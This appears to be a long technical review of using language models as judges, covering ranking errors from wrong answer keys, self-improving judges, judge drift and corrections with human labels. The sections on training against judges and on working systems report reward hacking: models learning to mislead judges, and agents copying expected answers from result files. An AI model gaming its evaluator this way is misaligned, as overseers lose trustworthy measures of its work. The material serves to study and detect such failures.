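| Candidate | True score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 40% | 82% |
| C | 75% | 100% | 78% | 94.4% |
| B | 90% | 89% | 60% | 86% |
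| D | 95% | 84% | 60% | 83% |

C comes first, 8.4 points ahead of B, although its true score is 15 points lower than B's. C's family link to the key writer explains only part of this lead. With a match rate of 60%, C would score 87%, still a point more than B.

D is the most accurate of the four but has only the third-highest judged score. Once a candidate is more accurate than the key, further improvement lowers its judged score, because each additional right answer replaces a wrong one that might have matched the key. If B improved from 90% to 97%, its judged score would drop from 86% to 81.8%, just below A's.

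A and B keep their order in the table although they face different error rates. This depends on how large B's true lead is. Vossler and colleagues give the exact condition under which a right-or-wrong judge preserves the order of two candidates whatever their true scores are. Apart from special rules for ties, it has these parts:

- The judge accepts the better candidate's right answers at least as often as the worse candidate's right answers.
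- The judge accepts the better candidate's wrong answers at least as often as the worse candidate's wrong answers.
- The judge accepts the better candidate's right answers more often than the worse candidate's wrong answers.

B doesn't meet this condition, because the judge accepts 89% of B's right answers and 100% of A's. With the error rates in the table, if B were right on 75% of the questions, it would score 81.7% and rank below A, even though its true accuracy would be 5 points higher.

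Even where the order is correct, the shrunken gap makes it harder to detect. On a test of 200 questions, B's judged lead of 4 points is only about one standard error, so a new sample of questions would put A ahead about one time in seven. The true lead of 20 points would be about five standard errors. It would take roughly 670 questions for the judged gap to reach two standard errors, but only 30 for the true gap. (These figures treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the candidates question by question is more precise, but the judged gap would still be less than one and a half standard errors.)

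### How large a gap has to be

Suppose again that the judge only compares answers with the key, and that a share e of the keys is wrong. Any judged gap between two candidates larger than 2e then points in the right direction, apart from sampling error. In the worst case, on a question with a wrong key, the better candidate answers correctly and loses the mark, while the worse candidate makes the key's mistake and earns it. The judged difference on that question is one point against the better candidate when it should be one point in its favour. This is an error of two points, so the judged gap can differ from the true gap by at most 2e.

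With 20% of the keys wrong, the order is certain to survive only where the gap is more than 40 points. With 5% wrong, a gap of more than 10 points is enough. A more accurate key also makes family links less harmful. If the key in the example were right on 95 questions, C would score 79.9% and B would score 93%, so B would keep its place.

On the engineering benchmark's scale from 1 to 5, a single wrong key could in theory shift the gap between two candidates on that question by 8 points, from a 4-point lead for one to a 4-point lead for the other. GPT-5 would keep its average lead of 1.52 points over Llama 3.1 8B unless at least 19% of the keys were wrong. Its lead of 0.17 over Claude Sonnet 4 would be safe only if fewer than about 2% were wrong. Naser and colleagues' estimate of 1.7% would be just low enough, if it really were an upper limit.

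Most wrong keys would shift the gap far less than this. If each one shifted it by 2 points, errors in 8.5% of the keys would be enough to create GPT-5's whole lead over Claude Sonnet 4, but it would take errors in 76% to create its lead over Llama 3.1 8B. The calculation also assumes that the judges make no mistakes. Still, it suggests that the gap between the top and bottom of the table is real, but that the order of the top two depends on facts about the key that nobody has checked.

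The same caution applies lower in the ranking, where Mistral 7B finished 0.06 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With more than 5,000 questions per candidate, this difference is statistically significant, and Naser and colleagues suggest that size alone doesn't determine performance. That may be true, but a gap this small could also come from a slight bias toward Mistral in the answer key or the judges' scoring.

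### Five benchmarks with a ranking to compare

Vossler and colleagues tested how well rankings hold up on five sets of questions. Language models judged the answers without a key, and the researchers compared the results with official answers or human marks where these existed. For three of the sets, they used 19 candidates and two deliberately imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

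They first estimated each ranking assuming that a judge treats all candidates alike. Then they allowed increasing differences in treatment and measured how strongly the new ranking correlated with the first. The table shows this correlation at the largest difference tested, and then the correlation between the judges' average scores and the reference ranking. The last two columns show how many candidates' reference ranks fell within a 95% interval. The usual interval reflects only the choice of questions, while the wider one also reflects uncertainty about the judges.

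| Question set | Marks | Stability when treatment may differ | Agreement with reference ranking | Ranks inside usual interval | Ranks inside wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | right or wrong | above 0.95 | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro (professional knowledge) | right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.88 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 3 grades | 0.86 | 0.77 | 37% | 74% |
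| SummEval (summaries) | 5 grades | above 0.95 | 0.89 | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 5 grades | above 0.95 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five rankings hardly changed. Stability seems to depend more on how far apart the candidates are than on the number of grades. MT-Bench, whose ranking was stable, compared six models that ranged from weak to strong, whereas many of the candidates on MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH had similar marks. The number of grades doesn't explain the difference, since MMLU Pro marks answers only right or wrong and had the least stable ranking, while MT-Bench uses five grades.

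A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. On four of the five sets, the usual interval contained it much less often, so a published ranking with narrow intervals can look far more certain than it is. The Omni-MATH result is the hardest to interpret, because its reference ranking came from the same kind of model judges, except that they were also given a reference answer.

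The researchers also simulated a strong family preference on GPQA. Whenever a Claude or GPT judge marked an answer from its own family as wrong, or was unsure, they changed the mark to right with a probability of 80%. The correlation between the judges' average and the true ranking was only 0.68, and adjusting the statistical model for self-preference raised it to 0.81. The simulated preference distorted the ranking much more than inaccurate judging alone, but didn't destroy it.

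### Models that rank one another

Other evidence comes from tests in which the candidate models set the tasks themselves and then judge one another. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) had 12 models write short texts with open slots. For each text, the model also wrote five sets of words to fill the slots, and each set had to make the text true of a different, unrelated subject, such as how bacteria, climbers or ants find their way. The models then rated one another's texts without an answer key. A model's total score combines the quality of its texts with its quality as a judge.

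These totals correlated at 0.98 with the same models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-written science questions, and at 0.94 among the top eight models. However, the 95% intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking overlapped except between second and third place and between eighth and ninth.

The ranking was also more stable than the ratings behind it. In three runs, the correlation with GPQA Diamond was between 0.92 and 0.97, but one judge's rating for spotting factual errors was 4.68, then 3.81, then 0.01.

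*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), whose software is called PeerRank, also used 12 models. The average score a model received from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores that models gave themselves had a weaker correlation with accuracy, 0.538 on TruthfulQA. The models may have known these public questions from their training, which could have made them better judges than they would be on new material.

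The models also wrote 420 questions. One of the researchers marked a sample of the answers, and across 540 of them these marks had a correlation of 0.52 with the peer scores. This is compatible with the higher figures, because a single answer's score contains a lot of chance variation, much of which disappears when researchers average hundreds of answers per model. A jury can therefore rank models well while often being wrong about individual answers.

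*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had eight models take turns writing a difficult question and its answer key. The other seven answered, and the models marked one another's answers. In mathematics, the resulting ranking had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 with three established rankings. In programming, the correlation was 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval, both sets of coding problems, and 0.52 with the coding ranking of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The established rankings don't always agree with each other either, since the correlation between LiveCodeBench and the Chatbot Arena ranking was only 0.36.

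None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of the engineering benchmark. The judges in the studies by Nordfors and by Margalit and colleagues had no keys. Guo and colleagues had every question and key checked by at least three people, who found no unsolvable or inconsistent items. When the researchers removed the keys from the judges' prompts, the ranking stayed largely the same. The results therefore show that juries of models can rank candidates roughly correctly, but they don't show what happens when a jury uses faulty keys.

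### What a high correlation leaves open

Suppose a jury ranks 12 models and swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every model is one place off, but the Spearman correlation with the true order is still 0.96, the same as the correlation between Metanym Game totals and GPQA Diamond. If six models in a ranking of eight were each two places from their true position, the correlation would be 0.71, the same as the correlation between the League's mathematics ranking and AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

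The ordinary correlation, Pearson's, has a related weakness. Suppose that a jury's score for each candidate equals the true score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the true scores of the candidates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is

20 / √(20² + 4²) = 0.98

If the candidates are closer together, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same jury's correlation is 0.71. The jury is as accurate as before, but the differences between candidates are smaller. With normally distributed errors, it would almost always put two candidates in the right order if they were 20 points apart, but only 64% of the time if they were 2 points apart.

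Researchers often test candidates that range from small, old models to the newest and largest, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A buyer usually chooses between two or three models near the top. The correlation of 0.94 among the top eight models in the Metanym Game is more relevant to that choice, but with so few models, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.99.

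The order of adjacent models in a ranking can also depend on how researchers combine the verdicts. Margalit and colleagues calculated both average scores and Elo ratings from the same judgments. Elo is a system from chess that updates two players' ratings after each game. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.755. Elo ratings don't account for the size of the difference between two scores, and they depend on the order in which the comparisons are processed. By contrast, correcting the average scores for each judge's strictness moved no model by more than two places and left the top five unchanged.

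### What judge-aware ranking models assume

A judge-aware ranking model, such as that of Qian and colleagues, estimates the quality of both the judges and the candidates. In a simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a judge prefers A to B are (a/b)^r, where a and b are the candidates' strengths and r is the judge's reliability. A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If A is three times as strong as B, the chance that the judge prefers A is 50% at a reliability of 0, 75% at 1 and 90% at 2.

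This treats a bad judge's errors as random, but a judge that consistently favors models from its own family makes systematic errors. A single reliability figure can't describe a judge that is accurate about most candidates and biased towards a few.

Such methods must also estimate each judge's reliability from the verdicts themselves. Nordfors rates judges on factual matters by how well they agree with one another, on the stated assumption that truth is the only thing competent judges share. In a simulation, a judge that copied the consensus but reversed a fifth of its verdicts lost most of its rating. It would lose just as much if the consensus were wrong about that fifth, even though it would then be the best judge on the panel.

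Vossler and colleagues allow a judge's treatment of candidates to vary, and they exclude marks within a model family. Their method still assumes that judges tend to give better answers better marks. Another version of their model, which didn't enforce this assumption, nearly reversed the true ranking on MMLU Pro (correlation −0.89). Its solution implied that judges accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and this fitted the verdicts just as well.

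A researcher could add a separate term for each judge's preference for each family. Estimating that term requires comparing the judge's verdicts with those of judges that don't share the preference. This comparison can't reveal favour that comes from the key, because every judge that follows the key gives candidate C the same unearned marks. The researcher can't distinguish those marks from ability using the verdicts alone.

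## Judges that improve by learning from their own verdicts

The ranking methods of Vossler and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next. Some developers now train a model on its own verdicts, so the judge changes with every round of training. A *self-improving judge* is one that learns from its own verdicts or those of a copy of itself.

### One round of the loop

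Self-Rewarding, a training method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one model as both writer and judge. A round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores every answer against a fixed list of criteria.
3. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the winner and less likely to write answers like the loser.
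5. The trained model starts the next round, in which it writes and judges again.

The pairs contain only answers, so the loop doesn't directly train the model to judge. But the same network writes and scores the answers, so training it to write differently can also change how it scores.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) added a step that also trains the judge. The model scored each answer 11 times, from 1 to 5, and explained each score in writing. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model compared its judgments two at a time and picked the more accurate one. The researchers call the model in this third role a meta-judge. The judgments that did best and worst in these comparisons became another training pair.

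The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. Judges tend to give long answers higher scores, and earlier loops had produced longer and longer answers, so the researchers chose the shortest answer among those that scored close to the top.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After training on answers that people had ranked | 25.5% | 24.2% |
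| After four rounds of Self-Rewarding | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| After four rounds of Meta-Rewarding | 39.4% | 29.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard uses harder questions. The human rankings account for 3.6 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard, and those 3.6 points came before the loop began. The difference between the two methods on Arena-Hard is within the margins of error.

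Both benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 chose none of the training pairs, so the gains reflect more than the model's high ratings of its own outputs. But a model still assigned the scores, and judges from different developers often rate the same kinds of answers highly.

### Better answers, a better judge or a looser one

Scores can rise from round to round because the answers improved, because the judge became more lenient, or because the judge became more accurate, which can also lower scores. *Judge drift* is a change in scores caused by a change in the judge.

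Suppose a candidate is right on 60% of questions, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The candidate's score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62%. After training on its own verdicts, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the same answers now score 73%. The judge has become worse, since 81% of its verdicts are correct instead of 86%. If it had instead learned to accept 95% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, it would have become better and the score would have dropped to 59%.

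The answers usually change too. If the candidate improves to 64%, the new judge gives it 75.2%, an apparent gain of 13.2 points. The old judge would have given the new answers 64.8%, so only 2.8 of those points come from the answers.

Drift that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their ranking. A rival that is right on 65% of questions would score 75.75% with the new judge, still ahead of the first candidate's 73%. But if the judge has become more lenient only toward wrong answers from its own line of models, the rival scores 0.95 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 68.75% and falls behind the first candidate, which is the weaker model. A self-improving judge could plausibly drift this way, because most of the answers it learns from are its own.

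To measure how far their judge drifted, Wu and colleagues had successive versions of it score answers by the original Llama model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, probably because of the meta-judge. When the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so the training pairs mostly taught the judge to give higher scores. The later rounds trained the model only on answering, not on judging.

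There is much less evidence that the judge became more accurate. On 170 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 went from 56.0% to 57.4% over the four rounds, a change well within sampling error. Agreement rose more, from 55.8% to 64.5%, on pairs that the judge had picked as its best and worst answers, but training on the human rankings had already brought that figure to 61.7%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds.

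### Training answers to pass

A judge can also become less reliable without changing, if a model trains to satisfy it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and marked them right or wrong without an answer key. It then learned to prefer the answers it had marked right. Zhou used the official solutions only to check the results.

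After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with almost no reasoning. The reason is that inflation depends on how many answers are wrong. If p is the share of right answers, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false acceptance rate, then

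inflation = (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − s)

The inflation can never exceed 1 − p, where p is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A lenient judge can therefore add up to 80 points to the score of a model that is right 20% of the time, but at most 10 points if the model is right 90% of the time. When the model was allowed to reason and got about 84% of answers right, inflation was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89%, there was none. We can therefore conclude little from the result about questions that a model finds easy, but it is a warning about the hard ones on which developers most want to see progress.

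This wasn't judge drift. The original version of the judge, held fixed, accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards in a check on 128 questions. The wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They were also shorter on average, so the judge wasn't just rewarding length. Judges that had played no part in the training accepted more of them too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
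|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Jury of three families, accepting only if unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Using that jury in the training raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which wasn't on the jury, rose from 56% to 85%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the official solution, the judge's scores barely became more inflated and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's approval as a reward, not from the training method itself.

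The same thing can happen without any training. In another experiment, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge chose the one it judged best. Compared with taking a program at random, this raised the share of programs that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%, but the judge's pass rate went from 20 percentage points above the true rate to 59 points above it.

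When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, inflation occurred in only three of five runs.

Zhou reduced the judge's false acceptances by changing the order of its steps. When the judge was told to recompute the solution and then check the candidate's answer against it, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was still in view. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which here was about 7%. When these verdicts were used as the reward, there was no inflation, but accuracy hardly improved.

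The remedy will usually be harder than it looks in this experiment, where the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the candidate couldn't reason and solved 20%. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own solution helps little on questions the judge gets wrong, and Zhou found a similar limit. In the coding experiment, the weakest judge became slightly worse when it had to solve the problem first.

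### When a second judge is misled as well

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge is safer to train against. They treated OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used these judges to reward three other models for their answers to everyday requests. GPT-oss-120B scored the results but gave no rewards.

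Some of the judges gave a score immediately. The models trained with these judges eventually received scores close to 9 from their own judge, but their scores from GPT-oss-120B rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Other judges reasoned before scoring. When the researchers read the answers of models trained with these judges, they found that the models scored well by misleading the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. One of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did so consistently in 100 examples. The usual test, in which an outside judge confirms the gain, did not reveal the problem, because the models also did increasingly well with GPT-oss-120B.

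The 8-billion-parameter model's answers also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a newer version of Arena-Hard. They scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. GPT-4.1 was misled even though it came from outside the experiment, judged answers to different questions, and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Rewriting GPT-oss-120B's instructions to warn against the behaviour didn't help.

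The other two models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the effect depends on the model. But the experiment shows why testing a judge before training isn't enough. The best judges with and without reasoning had both agreed closely with GPT-oss-120B (0.89 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those scores were measured on ordinary answers and didn't predict what would happen once a model had trained against the judge.

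### A judge that marks its own reasoning

The best case for self-improving judges is *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge to decide whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. The judge writes its reasoning and a yes or no for each item. A checker then reads the reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4, and that score is the only reward. The judge produces eight evaluations of each answer and learns from the ones the checker scores higher than the rest.

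The checker is a copy of the judge that the researchers update after every training step, so the reward can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. This happened in an early version, where the checker also answered yes or no to a list of questions. Training that made the judge say yes more often did the same to the checker, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker gave a single number instead, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

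The results for Qwen 3.5 9B show what the method can do and where it stops working. The hard criteria come from 100 prompts with human-verified verdicts. HealthBench compares the judge with doctors, and the summaries have human quality ratings.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| HealthBench, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
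| Choosing the better of two answers, accuracy | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks, accuracy | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries, correlation with people | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Without human labels in the reward, the judge had improved on every test by step 130, including tests from fields it hadn't trained on. By step 200, it was still improving on the hard criteria but had become worse than the original model on professional tasks and summaries. The checker had started giving 3s and 4s to mediocre reasoning, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify those scores.

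The researchers themselves say that improvement without an outside anchor is "inherently bounded", and they use the 100 human-verified prompts to decide when to stop. They combine the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, as a share of its scale:

index = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

The judge learns from the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both can be wrong, so the checker's error counts twice. The index peaked at 0.742 at step 130, which suggests that even then the checker's scores were off by about one point on its five-point scale. Choosing the step with the best accuracy on the hard criteria would have meant stopping at step 180, when the judge beat the original on only two of the four outside tests.

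The gain of 12.9 points on the hard criteria probably overstates the improvement, because the same prompts were used to help choose the stopping point. The gains of 1.6 to 3.4 points in the other accuracy tests are a better guide. The evidence that the checker has to learn alongside the judge is also weaker than the paper suggests. A checker that never changed was clearly worse, raising accuracy on the hard criteria only to 62.7%. But a larger model from outside the loop did almost as well on those criteria (73.1%) and better on summaries and on choosing between answers, although it did much worse on HealthBench.

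### Failures in working systems

Companies also run loops that change a model's instructions rather than the model itself. Another model rewrites the instructions, a judge scores the result, and the software keeps the version that scores best. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi reports on months of running such loops to review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. He describes eleven failures in the judge, the surrounding software, the human labels and the behaviour of the models under test.

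In one loop, a model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores for code closer to a set of reference scores. The model replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the reference scores were often near 3 and the judge had been giving too many 4s and 5s. The loop therefore selected the version with the placeholder as the best, and a person discovered the mistake.

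In another case, a program that processed human comments had recorded a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the contract checker correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked the report wrong. The loop then removed the tax rules from the checker's instructions, so an error that would have caused a single wrong verdict in a one-off evaluation made the checker itself worse.

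Wahi's other cases resemble what Zhou found in training. One loop learned to fill every explanation with the judge's preferred terms, which raised the explanations' pass rate from 23% to 80% without making the system better at finding problems. In an early test, models with access to old result files copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68% without access. The copying was discovered because one of those cases had a faulty key that no honest answer could match. Wahi now adds such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

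Rewriting the judge's criteria four times didn't bring its scores closer to the reference scores. Asking for the explanation before the score, instead of after it, raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%. But the original instructions had reached 46%, so the improvement over them was only three of the 54 code directories.

Wahi's main recommendation is that fixed rules should override a model's approval. For example, software can check that new instructions still produce readable output and don't lower the pass rate, and reject them if they fail, even if a model approves them. Across about fifty rounds, he counts 13 changes that such checks rejected or reversed. This overstates what the automatic checks did alone, because it includes the empty instructions that a person caught. The evidence comes from one company's small test sets and single runs, but the failures are specific enough that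 other developers can look for them.

### Systems that measure their own progress

Some research systems use model verdicts to report how much they have improved. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes and revises scientific hypotheses, ranks its ideas in a tournament where models compare them, and the results give each idea an Elo rating. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that ratings rose as the system used more computing time, and that when the system revised human experts' ideas, those ideas eventually overtook its own. The paper also notes that the rating is "not based on the ground truth".

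A judge that becomes more generous can't cause such a rise, because one idea has to lose each comparison. But many revisions could make ideas more likely to win comparisons without making them more likely to be true. To check the rating, the researchers grouped the system's answers to GPQA science questions by Elo and compared the groups' accuracy. They present the result as agreement between rating and accuracy, which is reassuring for questions with known answers. But a new hypothesis has no answer key, and a judge that can distinguish correct textbook answers from wrong ones may still predict poorly which experiments will succeed.

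Anthropic also used its own models as raters for its R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead. If a newer model rates the later months, a rise could mean that Claude is doing more of the work, that the newer model rates Claude's share of the same work higher, or both. Using one fixed model to rate all the months would remove the effect of a changing rater, but only people reading a sample of the work could tell whether that model overrates Claude throughout.

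### How to detect a change in the judge

The simplest protection against judge drift is to freeze the judge, keeping the model's weights and instructions the same. Developers can do this with an open model, but it is harder with a commercial one because the provider may change which model a name refers to. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study in which 12 judges marked school essays, guarded against such changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the data collection.

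A frozen judge keeps its original errors, and Zhou's results show that models can learn to exploit them. Developers will also eventually want a better judge, but a newer model isn't always one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models on four sets of judging tasks. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement.

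When the judge has to change, a fixed set of human-labeled answers can show what has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls this an anchor set. Because the set is fixed, the judge must have changed if the anchor scores move by more than its usual random variation. If only the scores on new answers move, the system under test is the more likely cause.

Suppose the anchor set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The judge in the earlier example accepted 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, or 55% of the total. After training, it accepts 95 right and 40 wrong answers, or 67.5%. Its anchor score has risen by 12.5 points although the answers are the same. The two groups need separate counts because a judge could get worse, accepting 80 right and 30 wrong answers, and still accept 55% of the total. The next section explains how to use these counts to correct the scores.

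Anchors only work if they stay out of the training data and resemble the answers the judge now marks. A judge can score old anchors perfectly and still accept new kinds of mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, training produced 255 wrong answers that all three judge families accepted. At least one family hadn't accepted the earlier answer to each of those questions, and for 117 of them, none had.

In the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz describes how this can happen to the whole field of search and question-answering systems. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people. Developers then build similar judges into their systems, to sort results or select training data, and the systems improve, including by human assessment. But once most systems use such a judge, leaderboard scores increasingly reflect how closely a system resembles the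 judge. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method, which would give that method a perfect score.

She argues that juries, hidden labels and varied prompts offer only temporary protection, because developers can build anything an evaluator uses into their own systems. She recommends comparing the judge with fresh human judgments of the current systems in every evaluation cycle, since a developer can train on old human labels as easily as on a judge's verdicts. This makes evaluation more expensive, but people need to read only enough answers to test the judge, which can still mark the rest.

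### Rankings across judge versions

It is risky to compare scores from different versions of a judge. Suppose candidate A answers 60% of questions correctly and gets 62% from the old judge in the earlier example, while candidate B answers 55% correctly and gets 70.25% from the new judge. B seems to be about 8 points better, but if the new judge also marks A's old answers, A gets 73%, which is higher than B's score.

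The safest comparison uses one judge version to score all candidates, which requires developers to keep the old answers. The resulting ranking is as trustworthy as any other from that judge, and it still depends on the judge treating the candidates alike. If the old and new judges rank the same answers differently, developers have to use the human labels to decide which judge is right.

An anchor set can sometimes make rescoring unnecessary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) groups changes in a judge by how developers can respond. If the new judge has only moved all scores up or down, developers can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it ranks some answers in a different order, no conversion can correct for that, and the new judge has to score the old answers again. If it can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, developers should withhold its scores.

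The test has to use answers from the same field and take place before the new judge marks anything that matters. If the anchors include answers from both the judge's own model family and others, they can also reveal the one-sided drift that put the 65% rival behind the weaker candidate. Without anchors, a higher score on a leaderboard that mixes judge versions could come from either a better candidate or a more generous judge.

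## Correcting scores with a sample of human labels

The judge that drifted in the earlier example accepted 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a candidate with a true score of 60% received 73%. Anyone who knows those two rates can calculate the true score from the 73%. The rates have to come from people who mark a sample of the answers, so the accuracy of the correction depends on that sample.

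### Working back from known error rates

As in the discussion of rankings, the judged score is f + (s − f) × p, where p is the true share of right answers, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false acceptance rate. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

true score = (judged score − f) / (s − f)

For the drifted judge, this is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%. The same calculation for the judge before it drifted, (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70, also gives 60%.

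Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. Its width depends on this variance:

variance = [j(1 − j)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here j is the judged score, n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled to measure the judge's rates.

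Dividing by (s − f)² widens the interval. When s − f is 0.55, each point of error in the judged score becomes 1.8 points in the corrected score. The table shows the effect for 1,000 judged answers, using an anchor set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judged score, uncorrected | 73% ± 2.8 |
| Corrected score, if the two rates were known exactly | 60% ± 5.0 |
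| Corrected score, with rates from the 200 anchor answers | 60% ± 9.8 |
| 200 human labels on the candidate's own answers, no judge | 60% ± 6.8 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is 13 points off. The last row is a problem for the method because having people mark 200 of the candidate's answers directly would give a more precise result without the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers is worth using only if that accuracy is above about 85%. A judge with 90% accuracy helps only for candidates that answer between 17% and 83% of questions correctly, which excludes many of the strongest. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested did better than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, GPT-4.1 mini did better than human labels alone.

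In repeated trials, Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the Chatbot Arena labels to correct GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on six candidates. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Choosing which answers to label can narrow an interval slightly. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten right answers and ten wrong ones first, then splitting the remaining labels according to the judge's errors. For the drifted judge, the best split of 200 labels is about 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, which would narrow the interval only from ±9.8 points to ±9.6.

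### Prediction-powered inference

Another method measures the judge's average error directly. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*:

estimated score = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human mark − judge's mark) on a labelled sample

Suppose the drifted judge has marked 10,000 of the candidate's answers and accepted 73% of them. People then mark a random 100 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

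| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say right | 55 | 3 |
| People say wrong | 16 | 26 |

People accept 58 of the 100 answers and the judge accepts 71, so the mean difference is −13 points. The estimate is 73 − 13 = 60%.

A biased judge doesn't bias this estimate. The judge's average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error over all the answers, so subtracting it removes the bias. If the judge accepted every answer, its mean would be 100%, the difference in the sample would be −42 points, and the estimate would be 58%, the same as from the human labels alone.

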